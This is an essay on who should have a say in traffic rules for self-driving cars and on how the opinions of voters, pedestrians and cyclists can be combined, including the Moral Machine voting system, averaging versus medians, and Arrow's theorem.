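Under the most inclusive test, which Fung and Gray (2024) describe in *The All-Affected Principle*, people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them. The cyclist easily passes this test because the town's rule changes her chance of getting hurt, wherever she lives.

Who a decision affects depends on its outcome. If the town bans overtaking, it affects every delivery firm that uses the road, but if it keeps its present clearance, nothing changes. Nobody could list the people actually affected until the vote was over. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Democratically Binding* (2011), interprets the principle as including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, which ideally means giving everyone in the world a vote on everything. He accepts that this may be politically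 impossible, but he thinks including too many people does little harm, because those with no interest at stake will vote at random and make no difference.

That seems optimistic about traffic, since people who have never seen the road might still vote on it out of loyalty to a party or dislike of cyclists. Goodin concedes that such non-random votes would be a concern. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts his reading of the principle as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle can then no longer draw a boundary, which is what people wanted it for.

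A person can also be affected by a decision without deserving a vote on it. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, borrows an example from Robert Nozick in which a rejected suitor may be deeply affected by a woman's choice of husband but has no right to a say in it. Valentini argues that affected people are often entitled only to have their interests considered. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and rejects all five of the reasons it considers for giving affected people a right to take part.

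The suitor's case is a poor comparison for the cyclist's, though, because the woman has a right to choose her own husband. Nobody has a natural right to decide how much room vehicles leave everyone else, so the cyclist's claim to a say rests on more than being affected.

### Everyone subject to the rule

A narrower test gives a say to everyone subject to a decision. Valentini distinguishes two senses in which people can be subject to one, either because an authority coerces them by threatening penalties or because it gives them commands it expects them to obey.

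The test produces an odd result when applied to a single rule. A law on passing distance binds the company that programs the car, under threat of penalties, but requires nothing of the cyclist, so the company would get a say and she wouldn't. To avoid this, a defender has to apply the test to traffic law as a whole, which also governs where cyclists ride and when pedestrians cross. The cyclist from the next town is then included, since traffic law binds her every morning.

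A tourist who hires a bicycle for the afternoon is subject to the same road rules as a commuting cyclist. Goodin notes that visitors must obey road rules they had no part in making, and he treats this as a tolerable exception because the vote belongs to people who intend to stay. By that reasoning, the commuter has a better claim than the tourist to a say in the rules. Being subject to a law is too crude a measure to capture this difference. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* argues more generally that the subjection test picks out the wrong people, whether subjection means coercion or legal obligation.

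Usually, the people who live in a place decide its rules. In *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin explains that this once made sense because neighbours deal with one another more often, more deeply and more predictably than strangers do. He thinks globalisation has largely broken that link between living near people and interacting with them. The link still holds fairly well for bodily danger on the road, because a car can only hit somebody near it. But one company's driving software may operate in a dozen cities.

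The simplest remedy for the cyclist is to let a county or state that contains both towns make the rule. This gives her a vote, but most voters in the larger electorate never use that road, and the people who ride it every day have even less influence than before.

### Influence in proportion to stakes

Both of these tests only sort people into those who get a say and those who don't. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose instead that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, so someone with no stake gets no formal say. A stake is the difference the available options make to a person's interests, understood as human flourishing and not just money. Strong feelings don't count as a stake by themselves.

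On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. When stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people who hardly care about the result outvote people whose lives depend on it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this fails to show equal respect, the usual reason for giving everyone the same vote.

The table applies the three tests to a rule about speed and clearance.

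| Group | Affected | Subject to traffic law | Size of stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Yes | Yes | Moderate: journey time and some danger |
| Owners | Yes | Yes, and they must make the cars comply | Mainly financial |
| Pedestrians | Yes | Yes | High: injury or death |
| Cyclists | Yes | Yes | High: injury or death |
| Other drivers | Yes | Yes | Moderate: delay and some danger |
| Children | Yes | Yes | High, but they can't vote |
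| Disabled people | Yes | Yes | Often high, and on both sides |
| Visitors from abroad | Yes | During their stay | Usually low, because they soon leave |
| People who would live if the vehicles arrived sooner | Yes | Yes, if they use these roads | Their lives, but nobody can identify them |

The two middle columns let in practically everyone, so most of the real disagreement is about the last one.

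Disabled people can have strong but conflicting interests, which a single "disabled people's vote" would hide. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2026), a submission from Britain's Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), points to the benefits for people who can't drive because of a disability, a stroke or epilepsy. A blind man might gain an independent way to get about, but he is also the pedestrian least able to see what a car is about to do.

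The people in the last row are even harder to place. Suppose a cautious rule delays robotaxis in a city of a million by one year, and 20 people die in crashes that the robotaxis would have avoided. Those 20 have votes on the rule like everyone else, but when it is made, none of them knows they will be among the dead. Each resident sees only a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying this way, which is too small to campaign about, but a proportional test still has to count all 20 deaths in full. The company that wants to launch will probably speak for these people, and it would be wrong to ignore the argument just because the company profits from it.

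### Why pedestrians have a special claim

The legal scholar Gregory Shill, in *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, describes pedestrians as "maximally exposed" to dangerous vehicles. They get none of a car's comforts, and few of its safety features protect them, while some may even endanger them. Shill compares this danger to pollution because car buyers have little reason to care about it. He was writing about ordinary cars, especially the growing size of American ones, but pedestrians are in much the same position when software does the driving.

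Pedestrians benefit if self-driving cars hit fewer of them, as Waymo's record suggests they do. But the benefit depends on what the cars replace. Clean Cities Campaign's *Whose streets?* (2026) accepts that a self-driving car may be safer than a human driver in a similar vehicle, but argues that it isn't necessarily safer than having fewer vehicles. A robotaxi makes the street safer if it replaces a drunk driver, but may make it more dangerous if it takes its passengers from a bus.

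Passengers also have a form of influence that pedestrians lack. If they dislike how a robotaxi drives, they can book with another company, and the first company loses a fare. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that leaving can sometimes be a fair substitute for having a say, as when customers choose between products in a market that works well. A pedestrian has no fare to withhold and can avoid the vehicles only by staying off the street, which hardly anybody can do for long. *Automated vehicles* (2025), which Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) submitted to a government consultation, says that if people give up walking or cycling because they fear the vehicles, regulators should treat this as harm. Injury counts would miss this harm, and might even fall as fewer people walked or cycled.

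Long-standing users of a street might also object that the terms on which they use it have changed. Valentini, an Italian living in Britain in 2016, felt more wronged by her exclusion from the Brexit referendum than by having no vote for the American president, although she thought the presidency mattered more. She explains this partly by saying that EU citizens had moved to Britain on terms that voters then changed without giving them a say. She admits that this argument is disputable, and it is weaker for pedestrians, because nobody promised them that traffic would stay the same.

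A more serious difficulty is that "pedestrian" describes what someone is doing at the moment, and most passengers walk the last stretch home. If everyone walked and rode equally, pedestrians would need no special voice, because each voter would already have both interests in mind. But some people can't afford to ride, and some are too young to book a car. Shill reports that Black pedestrians in the United States face a two-thirds higher risk of being killed than white pedestrians. The claim to a special voice belongs mainly to people who are often exposed to the cars but rarely ride in them.

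Being a stakeholder gives someone a claim to be heard, but it doesn't settle what the rule should be. For example, it doesn't settle whether a car may divert harm onto someone uninvolved.

### Equal or weighted votes

Suppose a town has 1,000 voters, of whom 700 mostly ride in cars and 300 mostly walk or cycle. They vote on whether self-driving cars must give cyclists more room, which would slow the cars down. Everyone votes in their own group's interest.

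| Weight of each walker's or cyclist's vote | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | Rejected |
| 2 | 600 | 700 | Rejected |
| 3 | 900 | 700 | Passed |

Suppose the walkers and cyclists really do have three times as much at stake as the riders. Each gains 3 units of wellbeing from the rule, and each rider loses 1. The 300 walkers and cyclists gain 900 units in total and the 700 riders lose 700, so the rule leaves the town better off by 200. With equal votes, it would still lose by 700 to 300.

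Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this. To choose between options *x* and *y*, give each person *i* the weight:

*weight = | f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y)) |*

*I<sub>i</sub>* measures how well the person's interests fare under each option. The function *f* can give extra importance to people who are badly off. If everyone votes according to their interests, the winner is always the option with the higher total of *f(I)* across the whole population, because each vote is weighted by the size of the voter's own gain or loss, and counting the weighted votes is the same as adding up those gains and losses.

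A town that knows all this still has a reason to vote, because it may know how much a question matters to people without knowing what they want. For example, some cyclists might prefer a quick, close pass to having a car follow them for half a mile.

Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, give a similar example, in which 10% of residents are renters who might lose their homes and 90% are homeowners worried about property values. They show that without information about stakes, there is no limit to how much worse the winner of an ordinary vote can be than the best option. Even rough estimates of the stakes help a good deal, because if they are wrong by some factor, the limit on the loss grows only by that factor. In the town, the result changes at a weight of 700 ÷ 300, or about 2.3, so an official who knows only that the stakes differ by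 a factor of 3 to 10 can still work out which option wins the weighted vote.

An official who sets the figure between 2 and 3 in effect makes the decision. The town can't avoid this by voting on the weights, because the 700 riders would choose a weight of 1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would derive stakes from a theory of social justice, but people disagree about justice at least as much as they do about clearance.

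Weighting votes by what each party has at stake might also favour the rich. A company with thousands of cars could say that it has more to lose than any cyclist. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend weighting in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. They reply that the strength of an interest doesn't depend on the amount of money involved, so a small group of poor people may have more at stake than a billionaire. They admit that some rich people have so many interests that they would still have more influence than some poor people. This is a large concession, because a car company can afford economists to measure its losses and most cyclists can't.

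One way to avoid official weights is to give everyone the same amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, as Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014. Flanigan and colleagues explore a related scheme. If each voter in the town had 10 points to spend on a ballot of several traffic questions, and the riders put 2 points each on clearance while the walkers and cyclists put 5, the extra room would win by 1,500 to 1,400. The scheme works less well when some people have more at stake on every question, as a courier who cycles all day might, because they would soon run out of points. The guarantee that Flanigan and colleagues prove also weakens as voters' total stakes become more unequal.

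The best argument for keeping votes equal is that a vote also expresses a person's standing. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that the public may not accept any justification for giving one group extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves refuse to weight adults' votes by moral competence, because a publicly recorded low score would hurt people. Being assigned a low stake is less insulting than being given a low competence score, but a rider whose vote counts for a third of his neighbour's may still feel insulted.

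Wins and losses may not even out over time under equal votes, though some people defend equal votes on that ground. Angell and Huseby describe three people who face three decisions, each of which matters immensely to a different one of them and hardly at all to the other two. With equal votes, each person can lose the decision that matters most to them, two to one. The three could avoid this by trading votes, but trades would be much harder for 300 cyclists and 700 riders to arrange.

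A better defence is that people don't always vote selfishly. If just 201 of the 700 riders sided with the cyclists, the rule would pass with every vote counted equally. It would also pass, by 300 votes to 280, if three in five riders didn't vote, but the cyclists can't count on either happening.

It seems wiser to keep votes equal and to recognise unequal stakes through a legal limit on the danger to any one person, the choice of who sits on the committee that drafts the rule, and the right to challenge the rule in court. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count committees and judicial review among the practices their principle supports. These measures give a minority with much to lose more influence without giving its votes more weight, but only if the people running them listen.

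### Who gets heard

Shill argues that the Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 already obliges NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, to protect pedestrians, because the act refers to "the public" (Streetsblog, 2023). But a 1972 law required the agency to publish information on the "crashworthiness" of cars. According to Streetsblog (2021), the law defined that word as the protection a vehicle gives its passengers.

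Passenger safety then got most of the attention. In 2020 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NHTSA didn't consistently collect detailed data on the type and severity of pedestrians' injuries. Without such data, officials can hardly estimate what pedestrians have at stake. Pedestrian deaths reached 7,522 in 2022, the most in 40 years. WBUR (2024) reported that in September 2024, 58 years after the Act, NHTSA proposed its first rule on the safety of people outside the vehicle.

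Manufacturers have had less trouble getting regulators to listen. SlashGear's *US Government Proves It Cares More About Cars Than Pedestrian Safety*, citing Reuters, reports that they asked NHTSA to delay changes to its five-star safety ratings, including the addition of automatic brakes that detect pedestrians. Perez's (2026) *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* reports that in late November 2026 the agency moved to give manufacturers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to fit such brakes to all new cars. The head of NHTSA said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary, and found it especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the arrival of self-driving cars that use automatic braking to avoid crashes.

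This suggests industry influence but is far from proving it. A regulator may agree with manufacturers because they are right about the technology, and unreliable brakes would help no one. The agency has also begun to pay more attention to pedestrians. In September 2026 it published its first pedestrian protection results, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*). These decisions show how the agency has treated pedestrians in general, but they all concern conventional cars, so they don't show how it will treat pedestrians when it writes rules for driving software.

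Safety and city groups have made demands that a question about clearance alone would not reveal. Clean Cities Campaign wants local authorities to control how, where, when and in what numbers robotaxis operate. It also wants more 20 mph limits and a congestion charge that discourages empty trips, with exemptions for disabled people who depend on motor transport. CIHT wants the vehicles to prioritise protecting vulnerable road users, and opposes adding guard rails or restricting where people may walk to suit the vehicles. RoSPA wants operators to report near misses and regulators to collect feedback from all road users, including horse riders.

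Several of these demands are more about what goes on the agenda than about what is decided. A city could hold a fair vote on how much room robotaxis should leave cyclists and still shut out everyone whose main concern is the number of robotaxis. This makes Goodin's insistence on "any possible agenda" seem less extravagant.

### Can organisations speak for pedestrians?

Pedestrians have no membership list and hold no elections, so groups that speak for them have to earn the role in some other way. Goodin suggests that a guardian, someone who represents people who can't represent themselves, should know what is in those people's interests and have the will to act on it, particularly when the guardian's own interests differ.

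RoSPA prepared its response with its road safety committee and a working group on automated vehicles. CIHT relied on experts among its more than 10,000 members, who plan, build and run roads. Both organisations know much more about crashes than the average pedestrian, but neither asked a representative group of pedestrians what they wanted. Families for Safe Streets, an American group for people dealing with a death on the road, is clearly committed, and its members know what such a death does to people. That experience is a reason to hear them, but it also makes them an unusual sample of pedestrians, since they may accept more delay to prevent a death than most people would.

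These groups can therefore give evidence on pedestrians' behalf, but they can't consent for them. A regulator that ignores the evidence will probably write a worse rule. If a campaign agreed with a manufacturer that a one-metre clearance was enough, a cyclist who had never heard of the campaign wouldn't be bound by the deal, and she couldn't vote the campaign's leaders out. RoSPA's proposal to collect feedback directly from road users would supply some of what these groups can't, provided that regulators also reach people who don't normally fill in forms.

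### Children and others without a vote

Children walk and cycle, never drive, and can't vote. Goodin discusses proposals to give parents extra votes to cast on their children's behalf. He thinks this could work well because parents usually know their children and want them to flourish, though he suspects grandparents would be more disinterested. Brighouse and Fleurbaey disagree with him about the main political questions. They think parents are good judges of a child's short-term interests but have no special insight into the long-term ones, so they would spread the representation of children over the whole electorate.

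Suppose the town of 1,000 voters also has 500 children, 350 of them in households that mostly ride. Suppose too that children are better off if cars leave more room, and that adults keep voting in their own group's interest.

| Who casts the children's 500 votes | For more room | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 450 | 1,050 |
| All adults, half a vote each | 450 | 1,050 |
| An independent trustee | 800 | 700 |

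Giving parents extra votes does nothing for the children here, because parents are also drivers, sometimes in a hurry on the school run. Spreading the extra votes across all adults works no better. Both methods depend on adults setting aside their own convenience when they vote for a child, and if adults did that reliably, children would hardly need the extra votes. A trustee avoids this conflict of interest, but somebody has to appoint one, and 500 votes is a lot of power for one person.

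It may be better to protect children through duties than through votes, because duties don't depend on a majority of riders considering children when they vote. Goodin takes this approach to people in the distant future, whom nobody can represent personally. He suggests a commissioner who could complain, perhaps in court, when a government breaks specified duties towards them. For children, lawmakers could require a company to prove, before putting its cars into service, that they detect small children as reliably as adults.

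The same approach suits foreign residents and tourists, who need protection from the cars whether or not they get a vote. Future road users raise another problem, because today's voters may choose a clearance that later voters would reject. Goodin argues that no electorate may bind the ones that come after it. This principle is fairly easy to respect for driving software, because a legislature can give the rule an expiry date and a company can change the clearance across its fleet with an update.

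## Combining many opinions by vote

Writing a rule by public consensus means turning the views of everyone with a claim to be heard into one decision. Procedures for doing this, such as voting and averaging, are called aggregation. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the Moral Machine data to build a voting system for dilemma cases. They reasoned that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles a programmer could use, so a car might act on society's combined opinion instead. This is the system that Hubert Etienne objected to.

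### From clicks to a decision

The system works in four steps:

1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, about 14 each.
2. Learn from each person's choices how much weight they give to each feature of an outcome.
3. Average the 1.3 million lists of weights into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

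The car would use the fourth step only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle what to do.

The system describes each outcome with 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many of each of 20 kinds of character would die, and how many would die in total. A voter's score for the outcome multiplies each number *x* by that voter's weight *w* and adds up the results:

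*score = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>23</sub>x<sub>23</sub>*

A simple sum of weighted factors can't capture every moral view. For instance, it gives illegal crossing the same weight whoever does it, so it can't represent a voter who would hold it against an adult but excuse a four-year-old.

People also answer inconsistently, so the model adds random noise to every score. If one outcome scores 1 point higher than the other, the voter is expected to choose it about 84% of the time, and almost always if the gap is 4 points. The software looks for the weights that make her actual answers most likely.

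Suppose a car's brakes fail. It can stay on course and kill two pedestrians, or swerve into a wall and kill its only passenger. The table shows three voters with invented weights.

| Voter | Weight per pedestrian killed | Weight per passenger killed | Score for staying on course | Score for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | −3 | −4 | −3 | Swerve |
| Second | −2 | −3 | −4 | −3 | Swerve |
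| Third | −1 | −6 | −2 | −6 | Stay |
| Average | −1.67 | −4 | −3.33 | −4 | Stay |

Two of the three voters want the car to swerve, but averaging the voters' weights keeps it on course because the third voter's weight on passengers is so large. In this model, large weights mostly reflect consistent answers, so hers doesn't mean she cares more than the others. Someone who always saved the passengers without much thought can have more influence than someone who found the choice hard.

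Ideally, the researchers would have given every voter equal importance. In the example, that means averaging the three voters' chances of choosing to swerve (84%, 84% and almost zero), which gives 56%, a narrow win for swerving. But a car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged the weights as a shortcut. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the shortcut gave the same answer as a much slower count of the modelled voters' rankings 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% of the time when there were ten.

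The shortcut evidently works well, but the test only compares one calculation with another. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. The learned weights may be quite inaccurate, since 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with 20 features and 20 voters, the learned weights led to the right choice among five options about 75% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 88% of the time with 100. Some of these errors cancel out in a larger crowd. Later researchers improved the predictions by assuming that people's weights are similar, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights.

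### When all the voting rules agree

The fourth step seems to require a voting rule, and there are many. Plurality picks the option that the most people rank first. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the option with the highest average score will win or tie for first place under any voting rule that meets three conditions, so they did not need to choose among such rules. The rule must treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never penalise an option because a voter moves it up their ranking. Plurality, Borda and Copeland all qualify.

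The theorem holds because the system models all the rankings in the population as one shared set of scores plus random noise of the same size for every option. If staying behind the cyclist has a higher shared score than passing wide, any ranking that puts staying behind above passing wide is at least as common as the same ranking with those two swapped. The model therefore has no separate group of supporters of passing wide that another voting rule might favour, so every qualifying rule gives the same answer.

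Real disagreement often isn't noise. Suppose 100 residents of another town rank the three ways of dealing with the cyclist like this:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Pass close | Pass wide | Stay behind |
| 35 | Stay behind | Pass wide | Pass close |
| 20 | Pass wide | Stay behind | Pass close |

Passing close wins a plurality vote with 45 first places. Passing wide wins the Borda count with 120 points, against 90 for each other option. It also wins under Copeland's rule, because it beats passing close by 55 to 45 and staying behind by 65 to 35. A two-round election, which doesn't meet the third condition, would eliminate passing wide and then elect staying behind by 55 to 45. The residents belong to three camps with different priorities, and their votes could not come from a single set of scores with noise added.

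Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the theorem to more voting rules. They think the agreement among rules helps designers, who can defend a car's decision by citing the merits of all of them. That defence would not help much in this town, where the rules disagree. Fioravanti and colleagues also show that, without the restriction on preferences, many well-known rules can choose one option over another even when at least as many people prefer the rejected one. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that their theorem would not apply if they summarised society as several groups.

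### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step. They imagined a population made up of a majority and a minority, with everyone in a group holding the same views. The two groups' weights can be drawn as two arrows of equal length. The groups agree on every case if the arrows point the same way, on half of all randomly chosen cases if the arrows are 90 degrees apart, and on none if they point in opposite directions.

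Suppose 70% of people care only about how many victims there would be, and 30% only about whether the victims were crossing legally. Their arrows are at 90 degrees. Averaging gives the number of victims a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. The resulting arrow is 23.2 degrees from the majority's, because the tangent of 23.2 degrees is 0.3 ÷ 0.7. In the cases where the groups disagree, Feffer and colleagues show that:

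*minority's share of wins = angle between average and majority ÷ angle between minority and majority*

The minority therefore wins 23.2 ÷ 90, or about 26%, of the disputed cases, slightly less than its share of the population. If the two groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, the average is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 18.8 ÷ 150, or about 12.5%, of the disputed cases.

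| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Angle between average and majority | Disputed cases the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

When the minority's arrow points 150 degrees away from the majority's, including it in the average mostly shortens the majority's arrow and turns it only a little. The shortening doesn't help the minority, because only the average's direction affects the car's choices. Minorities therefore lose the largest share of disputes when they disagree with the majority most.

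Averaging still gives the 30% minority more influence than a separate vote on each case, where a united 70% would win every dispute. It looks unfair only if influence should be proportional to a group's size, and that standard doesn't suit every dispute. For example, if the 30% want cars to spare executives before homeless people, they shouldn't win even one dispute in eight.

### Exaggerating to win

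So far, both groups have reported their weights honestly, but averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. A majority that cares only about the number of victims could pretend that it also wants cars to favour jaywalkers. If it shifts its reported arrow 25.4 degrees away from the minority's, its false weight on legality contributes 0.7 × sin 25.4°, or 0.3, to the average. This cancels the minority's honest 0.3, so the average points where the majority wanted and the minority has no effect on its direction.

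The minority can't fix this by exaggerating too. When the groups are at 90 degrees, its honest report already moves the average as far in its favor as any report could. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever the outcome is stable, meaning that neither group could do better by changing only its own report. For a 30% minority, a stable outcome exists if the angle between the groups is less than about 154.6 degrees. At larger angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

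According to Feffer and colleagues, the groups don't need to conspire as long as each person knows the size of the groups and the direction of the average, which is a lot for an ordinary resident to know. The analysis also assumes that people report their weights directly, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine only clicked on pictures and had nothing to gain by lying. But if their answers were going to be used to program real cars, a manufacturer or a campaign could have the resources to work out the best answers and send them to its supporters.

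### Medians, lotteries and votes on rules

Replacing the average with the median, the middle value, discourages exaggeration. Suppose five residents want cars to leave cyclists 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 metres. The average is 1.36 metres and the median is 1.2. If the last resident claims to want 4 metres, the average rises to 1.76 but the median doesn't move. This works well for a single number such as clearance, provided each person likes a result less the further it is from their own choice.

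In Feffer and colleagues' two-group model, taking the median of each weight separately leaves nobody with a reason to lie, but the majority still wins every dispute with the minority. In more varied populations, groups can manipulate this kind of median by coordinating their answers. With the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, even one person can gain by lying.

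Choosing one voter at random and using that person's weights would solve both problems. Lying can only hurt the voter who gets picked, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of supplying the weights. But the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that such a method suits "momentous social decisions", and Allan Gibbard, who studied it in the 1970s, called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. With cars, a single draw for the whole fleet would also subject every road user to the views of one stranger, who might care nothing for cyclists. A fresh draw for each case would spread the influence more evenly, but cyclists could not predict what the car behind them would do.

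Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, look for ways to give groups proportional influence without a lottery. Under the rules they study, a group with 30% of the voters that agrees throughout a series of decisions should get its way in about 30% of them. They tested these rules on the Moral Machine data by training a preference model for each of 197 countries and using the models as voters in 100 rounds, with 100 options in each. For comparison, they trained one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country.

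The combined model behaved much like a simple majority count, picking the most popular option in 84% of the rounds. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly among the countries and left the less satisfied ones better off. Chandak and colleagues generated options that countries disagreed about, because ordinary random dilemmas tend to produce very similar preferences. That similarity may also help explain why the averaging shortcut scored so well in Noothigattu and colleagues' tests.

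Proportional rules have drawbacks too. Under any of them, voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, and under some, the order of the questions can change the results. It would also be strange to apply them crash by crash, because a pedestrian could die just because it was the minority's turn to decide. They make more sense for a package of traffic rules. If a council settled ten questions together, cyclists who made up 30% of the voters might win three of them, perhaps including the one about clearance.

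That suggests having people vote on rules in the first place, and leaving weights to the engineers. Anyone can understand "leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres", whereas a list of 23 weights means little even to the person who supplied it. A rule about clearance also covers everyday driving, which the dilemmas leave out. But rules that are popular one at a time may not work together. Suppose three equal groups consider these proposals for a narrow road:

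| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
| Never cross the centre line | Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
| Never wait more than a minute behind a cyclist | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |

All three proposals pass by two to one, but if the lane is too narrow for a car to pass with 1.5 metres to spare, no car can obey them all. Each group was consistent, since it rejected one of the three. Somebody has to decide which rule to set aside, because the vote doesn't settle that. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with written principles for language models. Even if people help to choose the principles, someone must use discretion when those principles conflict.

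### Why choosing a voting rule is a moral choice

In the town of 100 residents, three reasonable ways of counting the same ballots produced three different winners. An official who knew the rankings could have chosen the outcome by choosing the counting rule. There are good reasons to think that no single rule is correct.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, so that whichever option is chosen, most voters prefer another. Suppose a town is deciding whether self-driving cars should pass cyclists close, pass them wide or stay behind them. A third of residents are in a hurry and rank passing close first, passing wide second and staying behind last. Another third, who cycle and dislike having a car close behind them, rank passing wide first, staying behind second and passing close last. The rest are afraid of oncoming lorries and rank staying behind first, passing close second and passing wide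 last. Two-thirds then prefer passing close to passing wide, two-thirds prefer passing wide to staying behind, and two-thirds prefer staying behind to passing close.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this is part of a general problem. He set conditions for what *The majority preference relation based on cone preference relations* (2019) calls a "reasonable" group choice. In the form usually taught today, they require a rule to produce a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are, follow any unanimous preference, give no single voter complete control, and rank any two options solely by how voters compare those two. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings satisfies all these conditions. Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because its assumption of a single noisy voter rules out most of the patterns of opinion that cause the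 problem.

So whoever picks a voting rule has to decide which condition to give up, and people can have moral reasons for different answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that are broadly acceptable over options with passionate supporters and opponents. That might suit a town that wants to avoid leaving anyone with their worst outcome, but it would not suit one that thinks a clear majority should get its first choice.

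The Borda count does not meet the last of Arrow's conditions, which can let whoever writes the ballot change the result. Suppose 60 residents prefer the close pass and 40 the wide pass, so the close pass wins. An official then adds a slightly wider pass, which everyone ranks just below the original wide one. The 60 give the close pass 2 points each and the original wide pass 1. The 40 give the original wide pass 2 points each and the close pass none. The original wide pass now wins by 140 to 120, although nobody has changed their mind about the first two options and nobody ranks the new one first.

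Averaging weights avoids Arrow's result because it uses how strongly people favour each option as well as how they rank the options. It also ensures that if every voter scores one option above another, the average score is higher too. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, weighted averaging is the only method that satisfies a stronger principle called extended Pareto, which says roughly that if two separate groups each prefer one option, the combined group must prefer it too.

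One of those assumptions is that everyone's scores are on a common scale. Setting that scale is a moral decision, because no survey can show how many of one person's points equal one of another's. Feffer and colleagues make every arrow the same length, so each person counts equally. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, the length depends on how people answered, which is why the third voter could outweigh the other two.

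Developers can lose even the guarantee about unanimous preferences if they skip the individual models and fit one set of weights to everybody's pooled answers. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that the usual ways of doing this can rank an option below one that every voter likes less. Because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, the best overall fit may get a close comparison wrong. Ge and colleagues designed a method that builds the final ranking from majority contests and never reverses a unanimous preference.

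The designers of a vote must choose more than the counting rule. Seth Baum (2020) argues that society has no single combined ethical view for a machine to find, so designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly conclude that combining people's opinions moves the moral commitments to another part of the system, often where they are hard to see. In the voting-based system, some of these commitments are in the list of 23 features.

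### What a legitimate vote would need

Noothigattu and colleagues say their system can arguably make "credible decisions" in dilemma cases. Even if it can, those decisions aren't necessarily legitimate. A vote with authority over road users would need several things the system lacks.

The people bound by the vote would have to accept its agenda, or at least have a fair chance to change it. Here the researchers behind the website chose the questions. They included gender and profession, which many people think a car should ignore, and left out clearance, speed and the option of treating people equally. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the features are contentious and do not cover how probable or severe the harm would be.

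Voters would also need to know what they were choosing. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, and expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out. However, averaging cancels only random errors, not mistakes that most people share. Visitors were also judging single crashes rather than policies, as Jaques objected.

Some of the same researchers helped build a better-informed version for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who already knew the work. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the models correctly predicted roughly 90% of their choices. Road users are much more numerous and scattered, but a panel of cyclists, drivers and pedestrians from one city could do something similar.

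A local panel would at least be choosing rules for its own streets. The Moral Machine's visitors came from all over the world, and most will never encounter a car in any given city. Feffer and colleagues cite a study in which Swiss residents' preferences on these dilemmas differed from those of people elsewhere, so a Swiss pedestrian could reasonably question why a worldwide average should govern cars in Zurich.

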